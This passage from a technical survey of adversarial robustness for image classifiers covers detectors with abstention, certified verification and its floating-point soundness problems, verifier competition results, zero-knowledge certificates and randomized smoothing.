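Conversely, a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. Tramèr's detector rejects any input that has a differently classified input within ε/2 of it. If an attacker moves x by up to ε and the classifier gives a wrong class, the midpoint between x and the attacked input is within ε/2 of both. The classifier is still correct at the midpoint, so the detector rejects the attacked input.

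Laidlaw and Feizi had already analysed a more general version in *Playing it Safe*. Their detector refuses any input within a chosen distance γ of a decision boundary. As for the abstain networks, a refusal counts as an error only when the image is clean. Their theorem gives:

- clean error = share of images on which the classifier is not robust at distance γ
- adversarial error ≤ share of images on which it is not robust at distance ε − γ

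Setting γ = ε/2 gives Tramèr's detector. A larger γ moves errors from the second line to the first. Laidlaw and Feizi tested this on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, using a PGD attack to estimate the distance to the boundary.

| γ | Correct on clean images | Refused | Wrong | Adversarial error under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.1% | 0% | 22.9% | 50.9% |
| 4/255 | 62.9% | 30.1% | 7.0% | 29.2% |
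| 8/255 | 49.7% | 47.7% | 2.6% | 11.7% |

A verifier can replace the attack in this procedure. Wong and Kolter pointed out that a certificate can serve as a detector if we refuse every input unless the verifier proves that the predicted class stays the same throughout the input's perturbation set. If the classifier is right on the original image, this detector flags every altered version that it misclassifies. The original lies in the altered image's perturbation set and the classifier assigns it a different class, so no sound verifier can certify the altered image.

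The detector also rejects clean images that the verifier can't certify. On Wong and Kolter's MNIST network, the gap between clean and verified error is 4.02% of the test images, which the detector would reject even though the network classifies them correctly.

### What the equivalence implies

Both constructions search a perturbation set for each input, and doing this exactly is intractable for a typical neural network. Tramèr's theorem therefore does not give a practical classifier, and it does not rule out fast detectors for problems where fast robust classifiers are hard to find. It also does not show that the two tasks are equally hard at the same distance, since detection at 8/255 corresponds to classification at 4/255. The theorem does not cover attacks that repaint a patch of the image, because patch size is not the kind of distance the proof requires.

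The constructions need no additional training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data, rather than computation, seems to limit robust classifiers. For example, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 can reach 100% accuracy under attack for the training images but not for new ones. So if a detector's claimed results imply a slow classifier far better than any known one, that should surprise us about as much as a direct claim to have built the classifier.

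Tramèr applied this test to 14 published detectors. Where a paper did not report robust accuracy, he estimated it by subtracting the rates of false alarms, missed attacks and clean classification errors from 100%. This estimate can be too low, because one image can count towards several of these errors. For 12 of the 14 detectors, the claims implied a classifier more robust than any known. The table gives five examples, including one of the two plausible claims, and its last column shows accuracy under attack.

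| Dataset | Size of attack | Accuracy implied by the detector at half that size | Best known classifier at half that size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 per pixel | at least 98% | 94% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.9 in Euclidean distance | at least 75% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | at least 81% | 59% |
| ImageNet | 10/255 per pixel | at least 76% | 30% |
| CIFAR-10 (plausible) | 8/255 per pixel | at least 66% | 79% |

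Most of the papers tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that were not adapted to the detector. Later attacks broke many of these detectors completely. But even a test adapted to the detector can be too weak. Raghuram and colleagues ran such a test on MNIST in 2021, and their results implied an accuracy of at least 74% against changes of up to 8.9 in Euclidean distance. The average MNIST image is within that distance of an image of a different digit, so an attacker could substitute that image.

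### Detectors trained against informed attackers

Laidlaw and Feizi also trained a classifier with an abstain class directly, using a method they call CARL. At each step, an attack looks for an altered image on which a wrong class scores higher than both the correct class and the abstain class. One version of the loss for that image is

−ln(probability of the correct class + probability of abstaining)

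The loss is small if the network is likely to either answer correctly or abstain. Ordinary PGD steps often jumped over narrow gaps between the regions where the network answers correctly and where it abstains, so Laidlaw and Feizi shrank the steps as the attack proceeds.

In one CIFAR-10 test at 8/255, the CARL network classified 68.1% of clean images correctly, abstained on 30.0% and misclassified 1.8%. The most effective of six attacks succeeded on 30.1% of images, and the six together succeeded on 35.8%. Since each attack missed images that another one broke, the true adversarial error may be higher. CARL's results pass Tramèr's test because no CARL network in the CIFAR-10 table can have a robust accuracy above 64.4% by his definition, well below the 79% he gives for classifiers at 4/255.

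Vashagh and Razavi-Far's own detector, from November 2026, leaves the classifier unchanged and trains a copy of it to check the original's answers. They call the copy a "verifier", although it doesn't prove anything. The detector refuses an input if the copy gives the classifier's predicted class too low a probability. Each class has its own threshold, set so that the detector refuses about 5% of clean images.

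During training, an attack searches for images that fool the classifier, mislead the copy and produce hidden values typical of the target class. The copy is then trained to classify these images correctly. The typical hidden values, called "activation signatures", guide the training, but the detector doesn't use them afterwards.

The table shows the false alarm rate and the bypass rate, the share of successful attacks on the classifier that the detector accepts. The last column covers attacks limited to a Euclidean distance of 3.0, which training did not include.

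| Dataset | False alarms | Bypass, PGD at 8/255 | Bypass, Euclidean attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5.55% | 57.23% | 95.63% |
| SVHN | 5.13% | 56.90% | 94.53% |
| STL-10 | 5.32% | 51.30% | 37.60% |

This is much better than the four standard detectors, but more than half of the PGD attacks still go undetected. Each attack targeted a wrong class chosen in advance, so an attacker free to pick the easiest wrong class would probably succeed more often. Most of the improvement comes from training against informed attacks. Without it, the bypass rate on CIFAR-10 rose from 53.80% to 99.80% in a single comparison. The signatures made the copy more accurate on clean images but weakened detection. Without them, the average bypass rate on CIFAR-10 fell to 51.07%.

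By Tramèr's cautious estimate, the CIFAR-10 result implies a robust accuracy of about 30% at 8/255, which is entirely plausible.

### Certified detection against certified classification

Because an attack gives only a lower limit on a detector's error and a proof gives an upper limit, these CIFAR-10 results at 8/255 are hard to compare:

| Detector | Evidence | Clean images wrong or refused | Adversarial error |
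|---|---|---|---|
| CARL | six attacks | 31.9% | at least 35.8% |
| One abstain class, 2021 | IBP proof | 55.60% | at most 63.63% |

CARL may be the better detector, but these figures can't settle it, because a stronger attack might raise its adversarial error above 63.63%.

Tramèr also compared certified detectors with certified classifiers at half the distance. His theorem is less informative here, because unlimited computation could certify any robust classifier by checking every input in the perturbation set. The results still match closely. He reports that the 2021 abstain network of Sheikholeslami and colleagues certified 37% of images at 8/255, while a CROWN-IBP classifier certified 39% at 4/255. The abstain network certified 32% at 16/255, and the classifier certified 33% at 8/255.

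Certified classifiers have improved since then. The next table compares the abstain networks with classifiers that cannot abstain, again on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AD-CERT is the distillation method of Melis and colleagues, and SortNet is a 1-Lipschitz network whose results they quote.

| Network | Abstain classes | Clean error | Verified error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sheikholeslami and colleagues, 2021 | one | 55.60% | 63.63% |
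| Baharlouei and colleagues, 2023 | several | 56.72% | 57.55% |
| MTL-IBP network from the 2026 competition | none | 42.81% | 64.51% |
| AD-CERT, 2026 | none | 46.31% | 64.16% |
| SortNet | none | 45.16% | 59.61% |

The 2026 competition network has nearly the same verified error as the 2021 abstain network, with a clean error almost 13 points lower. SortNet does better than the 2021 network on both measures. But several differences limit what we can conclude:

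- **Architecture.** The competition network, a CNN-7, is larger than the 2021 network and benefited from five more years of work on training methods.
- **Verifier.** The 2021 figure comes from IBP alone, while α,β-CROWN had up to 1,000 seconds per image for the competition network. On the network of Baharlouei and colleagues, replacing IBP with β-CROWN lowered the verified error by 3.90 points.
- **Definition of success.** The classifiers must give the correct class throughout the perturbation set, whereas the abstain networks may also refuse, even on the unaltered image. Tramèr's definition doesn't allow that last case, so his figures for the 2021 network may be too high by his own standard.

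The first two differences favour the newer classifier, and the third favours the abstain networks. A fairer test would train CNN-7 with and without abstain classes, check both versions with the same verifier and compare their Pareto fronts, as Kaulen and colleagues recommend.

Laidlaw and Feizi suggest weighing the two kinds of error by minimising

clean error + λ · adversarial error

where λ states how much worse a successful attack is than an error on a clean image. If we use the verified error as the adversarial error, the 2021 abstain network beats the 2026 competition network only if λ is above about 14.5. For the network with several abstain classes, the threshold is about 2.

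However, anyone who cares that much about attacks could use the competition network's certificate as a detector. The clean error would be 64.51%, because the detector refuses every image that α,β-CROWN can't certify, but the adversarial error would be at most 42.81%, the share of clean images that the network misclassifies. Of these four options, the plain classifier has the lowest total if λ is below 1 and the certificate detector does if λ is above 1, so neither abstain network is the best choice for any λ. Their remaining advantage is speed, since they need only one pass per input, while the certificate requires running a verifier on every input. A 1-Lipschitz network would largely remove that advantage, because its certificate needs only the margin.

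### Inputs that belong to none of the classes

Certified detection has had smaller drawbacks in a different problem, that of keeping a classifier's confidence low on images unlike its training data, even after an attacker alters them. GOOD, a 2020 method by Bitterwolf and colleagues, applies IBP to the classifier itself, so the classifier must be a shallow network, which lowers its accuracy.

In 2022, Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein, in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, avoided this with ProoD, which adds a small separate network to an ordinary classifier. The small network estimates the probability q that an image belongs to the kind the classifier was trained on. For K classes, the combined probability of class k is

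q · (classifier's probability of k) + (1 − q) / K

If q is near 0, every class gets a probability of about 1/K, whatever the classifier outputs. The classifier's probability can't exceed 1, so an upper bound on q gives an upper bound on the confidence. If there are ten classes and q provably stays below 0.2, the confidence stays below 0.9 · 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.28. Only the small network needs IBP bounds, so the classifier can have any architecture.

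The table shows results for classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and tested against photographs of house numbers from SVHN. The AUC is the chance that a random CIFAR-10 image gets a higher confidence than a random SVHN image, so 50% is no better than guessing. In the last two columns, an attacker may change each pixel of the SVHN images by up to 0.01. ATOM and ACET are earlier defences trained against attacks.

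| Method | CIFAR-10 accuracy | AUC, unaltered | AUC, guaranteed | AUC, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM | 93.63% | 94.4% | 0% | 24.1% |
| ACET | 93.43% | 99.3% | 0% | 4.6% |
| GOOD | 87.39% | 90.8% | 43.4% | 76.8% |
| ProoD | 94.99% | 98.3% | 53.3% | 54.1% |

ProoD is as accurate as an ordinary classifier, which reached 95.01%, but its guaranteed AUC here is only slightly better than guessing. GOOD had higher guaranteed AUCs on the other three test sets. On CIFAR-10, ProoD's guaranteed AUC was at most 1.4 points below its AUC under attack, so tighter verification, such as backward bounds, could raise this network's guarantee very little.

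A practical detector also needs a threshold. Meinke and colleagues found that if the detector has to accept 95% of normal images, no current method, including ProoD, can give a useful limit on how many altered out-of-distribution images it would also accept.

These methods keep their accuracy partly because they aren't designed to protect the images the classifier is meant to recognise. GOOD and ProoD give no guarantee if an attacker alters a photograph of a dog so that the network classifies it as a cat.

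### False alarms and forced refusals

*Robust Adversarial Classification via Abstaining* (Al Makdah, Katewa and Pasqualetti, 2021) proves that for a two-class classifier with fixed decision boundaries, enlarging the abstain region lowers the adversarial error and raises the clean error, however we choose the region. Refusing an input the classifier would have labelled correctly adds a clean error, while refusing one it would have labelled wrongly removes a possible success for the attacker. The theorem doesn't apply when training also moves the boundaries, so a method such as CARL could in principle lower both errors at once.

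Even a low false alarm rate can be a problem when attacks are rare. Suppose 10 of 10,000 inputs are attacks, and the detector performs as Vashagh and Razavi-Far's did on CIFAR-10 under PGD. It would catch about four of the attacks and raise about 554 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alarms would be real.

An attacker may also want the model to refuse. Laidlaw and Feizi suggest that a self-driving car could stop or ask a human to take over when it is uncertain. An attacker could then block a road by making cars uncertain. Neither the abstain networks' verified error nor Laidlaw and Feizi's adversarial error includes this harm.

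To rule out forced refusals, the network has to answer correctly throughout the perturbation set, which is ordinary certified classification. A detector that relies on certificates has to meet a stricter condition. If it refuses inputs within γ of a decision boundary, an attacker who can move an input by ε can force a refusal unless the input starts more than ε + γ from the boundary. If ε and γ are both 8/255, the original image has to be robust at 16/255. The CROWN-IBP network in Baharlouei and colleagues' comparison certified only 23.20% of CIFAR-10 images at that distance.

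## When can a certificate be wrong or beside the point?

A certificate can be false for the deployed network because of rounding, a faulty conversion or a bug in the verifier. It can also be true but cover too few inputs to be useful.

### Additions that depend on their order

The proofs behind backward bounds treat every weight and sum as an exact real number, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 1000, 1 and −1000 from left to right, it first rounds 1001 to 1000 and then gets 0. If it adds 1000 and −1000 first, it gets 1, the exact answer.

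In the common 64-bit format, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can give 0 while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1 (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025, *No Soundness in the Real World*). The order of additions in a deployed network depends on the hardware, the software library and how many inputs the network processes at once, and it can vary from run to run.

The verifier's own calculations are also rounded. The usual protection is outward rounding, which rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up. On the three-digit machine, 1000 + 1 becomes the interval [1000, 1010], and subtracting 1000 leaves [0, 10], which contains both the exact answer and the rounded answer of 0. But if the verifier subtracts first, it gets [1, 1], which misses the 0 that a network adding from left to right would output.

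Szász and colleagues proved that outward rounding always encloses the exact result. It also encloses the deployed network's result if the verifier uses the same precision and fixed order of operations. If the order can vary, the verifier has to find the order that gives the most extreme result, a problem Szász and colleagues suspect is NP-hard. CROWN and DeepPoly have the same weakness because they also add numbers in some order.

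To test existing verifiers, the researchers made five MNIST networks whose behaviour depends on the precision or order of additions. On the same GPU, one network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in batches of ten, but only 0.11% one at a time. The researchers ran eight verifiers, including β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and DeepPoly, in ten configurations, and every configuration wrongly certified images on at least two of the networks. For one network, the harmful order of additions is possible but did not occur in any environment they tried.

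### How much rounding matters for ordinary networks

Those networks were designed to mislead verifiers, but Murray (2026) also tested ordinary networks in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The certificates relied on a limit on how fast a network's scores can change with its input. The certifier used exact arithmetic, so any false certificate had to come from rounding in the network itself.

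Murray found false certificates for three image classifiers, where an input within the certified radius was classified differently from the certified input. These radii were at most about 0.000002, whereas the standard radii for these networks are 0.141 to 0.3 in Euclidean distance. At the standard radii, a PGD search found no false certificates for test images.

Murray then altered the weights so that rounding errors grew about a million times larger. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points and the certificates hardly changed, but the search now refuted 24 of them on MNIST, 204 on Fashion-MNIST and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9% of that network's certificates), and it may have missed more. Rounding therefore seems to be mainly a risk when the weights come from someone we don't trust. Certificates from a complete verifier may be more fragile, because such a verifier accepts any margin bound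 above zero.

Murray's remedy is to bound the network's rounding error over the whole perturbation set and require the margin to exceed that bound too. This reduced certified accuracy only slightly, except on CIFAR-10. Accounting for rounding can reduce certified accuracy much more in a backward pass. GPUPoly, a GPU version of DeepPoly that accounts for rounding, certified almost nothing on four of five image models in 32-bit arithmetic.

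A verifier may also check the wrong network. Developers usually convert a trained network to an exchange format before verification, and George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) warn in *TorchLean* that the converted version can differ from the original in details such as how it pads the edges of an image. If it does, the certificate applies to the converted version rather than the network in use.

### Testing verifiers with known answers

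Verifiers are large programs, and a bug can produce false proofs even when the method is sound. Such errors are hard to notice when nobody knows the right answer. In the 2023 competition, a tool called Marabou reported proofs for every property in the vision transformer benchmark. The results were later found to be unsound, but no other tool had a counterexample to expose them.

To test verifiers for errors, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, trained 26 small networks, each to misclassify a few chosen inputs while resisting attacks everywhere else. They kept only the 206 counterexamples that AutoAttack and a 5,000-step PGD attack with 1,000 restarts had failed to find. A verifier that reports a proof of any property these counterexamples violate must contain an error.

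The test exposed errors in α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. The errors in the first two came from the same bug in auto_LiRPA, a library they both use. An average-pooling layer moves a window across an image and averages the values inside it. auto_LiRPA treated each window as starting where the previous one ended, so it computed wrong bounds, without warning, for layers where this wasn't true. On one network with nine hidden counterexamples, both verifiers "proved" all nine false properties when they split neurons. The developers have since fixed the bug, but it shows that agreement between two verifiers is weak evidence that a result is correct if they share code.

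The SAT ReLU benchmark encodes each of 100 random logical formulas, half of which can be satisfied, as a ReLU network, using a construction much like the one in Katz and colleagues' hardness proof. An extra output rules out inputs that are not exactly 0 or 1. The right answer is therefore known for every property, including the 50 that have no counterexample.

### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

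The 2026 competition used both ideas, with a new set of 60 SoundnessBench properties. The table shows results for six tools.

| Tool | SAT ReLU: correct | SAT ReLU: penalties | SoundnessBench: correct | SoundnessBench: penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 100 of 100 | 0 | 59 of 60 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 100 | 0 | 53 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 100 | 0 | 27 | 8 |
| PyRAT | 89 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| CORA | 99 | 1 | 14 | 0 |
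| SuperSimple | 65 | 14 | 11 | 0 |

Ladner and colleagues count 1,135 incorrect results across the main track, a figure that includes missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. One tool, Agate, accounts for 955 of them, and its developer blames a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. The other twelve tools had 180 incorrect results and about 24,100 correct ones. Five of those twelve, including vibecheck and PyRAT, had no incorrect results.

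A clean record does not prove that a tool is sound. SobolBox reports "safe" when it finds no violation among the inputs it samples, and its developer calls these answers unsound. Even so, it gave 204 correct "safe" answers and received only two penalties. When tools disagree, the one reporting a violation must supply a valid counterexample, so a false proof can go unpenalized if nobody finds one.

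The organisers therefore need a strict definition of a valid counterexample. Earlier competitions allowed small violations of the constraints to make up for rounding. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and the property is that 1.00005 − x stays positive, which is true because its minimum is 0.00005. With a tolerance of 0.0001, x = 1.0001 would count as a permitted input, and there the expression equals −0.00005. The competition would then accept both a correct proof and a "counterexample" to it.

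In 2026, the input had to satisfy its limits exactly, and the organisers recomputed the output with a fixed version of one software library. If the output violated the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still got full points, but its answer could not be used to penalise another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the software that runs the network.

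### Proofs that a separate program can check

Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a proof of safety is harder to check because it covers infinitely many inputs. *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code* (2025) describes proving a mature verifier correct as close to infeasible. Instead, the verifier can produce a proof that a much simpler program, the proof checker, can confirm.

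Backward bounds suit this approach because finding good slopes and split multipliers takes far more work than using them. For the branch-and-bound proof in the running example, a checker would confirm that the three final cases cover every possibility, that each slope is between 0 and 1 and each multiplier is non-negative, and that one backward pass per case gives a positive margin. It could do this without any record of how the verifier found the slopes and multipliers.

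The checker has to be reliable too. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) notes that Marabou's own checker uses floating-point arithmetic, so rounding can affect it. Other researchers built a checker in Imandra, a system for proving programs correct, and proved that the checker is sound. TorchLean checks CROWN-style certificates in the proof assistant Lean, using the same definition of the network for running and verifying it. It can also model 32-bit arithmetic, but the proof does not cover the fast GPU code. Ladner and colleagues name mandatory proofs of safety as a long-term goal for the competition.

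### Certificates for secret networks

A checker normally needs the network's weights, which a company may want to keep secret. Zero-knowledge proofs are a cryptographic way to prove a statement without revealing the private data behind it. *Certified but Private* (Zhong, Merbaum and colleagues, 2026) presents PANDA, a system that uses them to prove CROWN bounds.

The owner first publishes a commitment, which cryptographically fixes the weights and intermediate results without revealing them, and then proves that each step of the CROWN calculation follows from the previous one. The hardest part is showing that a line stays above a curve such as tanh over a whole interval. The gap between the line and the curve can be smallest only at an endpoint or where their slopes are equal, so checking four points is enough. For CROWN's upper line over [−1, 1], these are −1, 1 and about ±0.46.

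Creating a proof for a four-layer ReLU network with 2.9 million parameters took just under four minutes on one processor core, and checking the proof took about ten seconds. CROWN alone took 0.44 seconds. The earlier system FairProof handled networks with only about 100 parameters.

PANDA's proofs apply to a version of the calculation rounded to integers, not to the floating-point network. Zhong and colleagues tested the effect of this rounding but did not bound it. Their timings come from variants of the cryptographic protocols that do not hide the weights. They expect full secrecy to slow proving only by a small constant factor. Azkaban, another 2026 system, accounts for the rounding in its proofs, but it is slower and its proofs are much larger. A customer would also need evidence that the service runs the network the owner committed to.

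### True certificates that cover too little

Even a correct certificate covers only one input and its perturbation set. A certified accuracy of 66% on CIFAR-10 is an estimate for new images of the same kind and doesn't guarantee anything about any particular one. We also don't know the correct class of a new image, so a verifier can show that the prediction stays the same throughout the perturbation set, but not that the prediction is correct.

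The usual perturbation set also leaves out many ordinary changes. Moving a photograph sideways by one pixel can turn a black pixel at the edge of an object white, a change of 255 steps, whereas ε = 2/255 allows only two. A certificate at this ε therefore doesn't cover such a shift, most rotations, or any other change larger than ε. It also doesn't cover rewording a sentence.

We can cover other changes by describing them with a few parameters and adding a layer that turns these parameters into inputs. In the running example, suppose x1 = x2 = t for a single parameter t between −1 and 1. Then z1 = 2t and z2 = 0, and the backward pass gives z3 ≤ t + 1 ≤ 2. The margin is at least 0.5, which proves the property for these inputs without any splitting. If we instead enclose these inputs in a box, we get the whole square again, where the backward bound on the margin is −0.5.

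The competition includes examples of both approaches. MetaRoom, the benchmark of tiny camera movements, records the lowest and highest value of each pixel and lets all pixels vary independently within those limits. This allows many images that no camera position would produce, which makes the property harder to prove.

Another benchmark tests a digit classifier on slanted handwriting. It places a generative network that produces slanted versions of a digit in front of the classifier, and verifies the two together over a small region of the generator's parameters. α,β-CROWN proved 64 of the 72 properties and disproved the other eight. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce in that region, but real handwriting may slant in ways the generator did not learn.

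### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids bounding neurons altogether. In the standard version, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter analysed in 2019, we add random noise to the input many times, run the network on each noisy copy and output the most common class. Suppose the noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and the network chooses the top class with a probability of at least p, where p is above one half. Then the majority answer can't change if an attacker moves the input by a Euclidean distance of less than

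R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, R is about 0.64. On a CIFAR-10 image, changing every colour value by 2/255 moves the input by about 0.43, so this radius covers the usual perturbation set at that ε. At 8/255 the distance is 1.74, which is too far.

Randomized smoothing only needs to run the network, so it works with any architecture and scales to full-size ImageNet classifiers, which are far too large for backward bounds to certify at comparable radii. But we have to estimate how often the network predicts the winning class under noise, typically from tens of thousands of runs per image, so each certificate has a small chance of being wrong, often set at 0.1%. The guarantee also applies only to the majority vote over noisy copies of the input, so the original network can still fail when used without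 noise.
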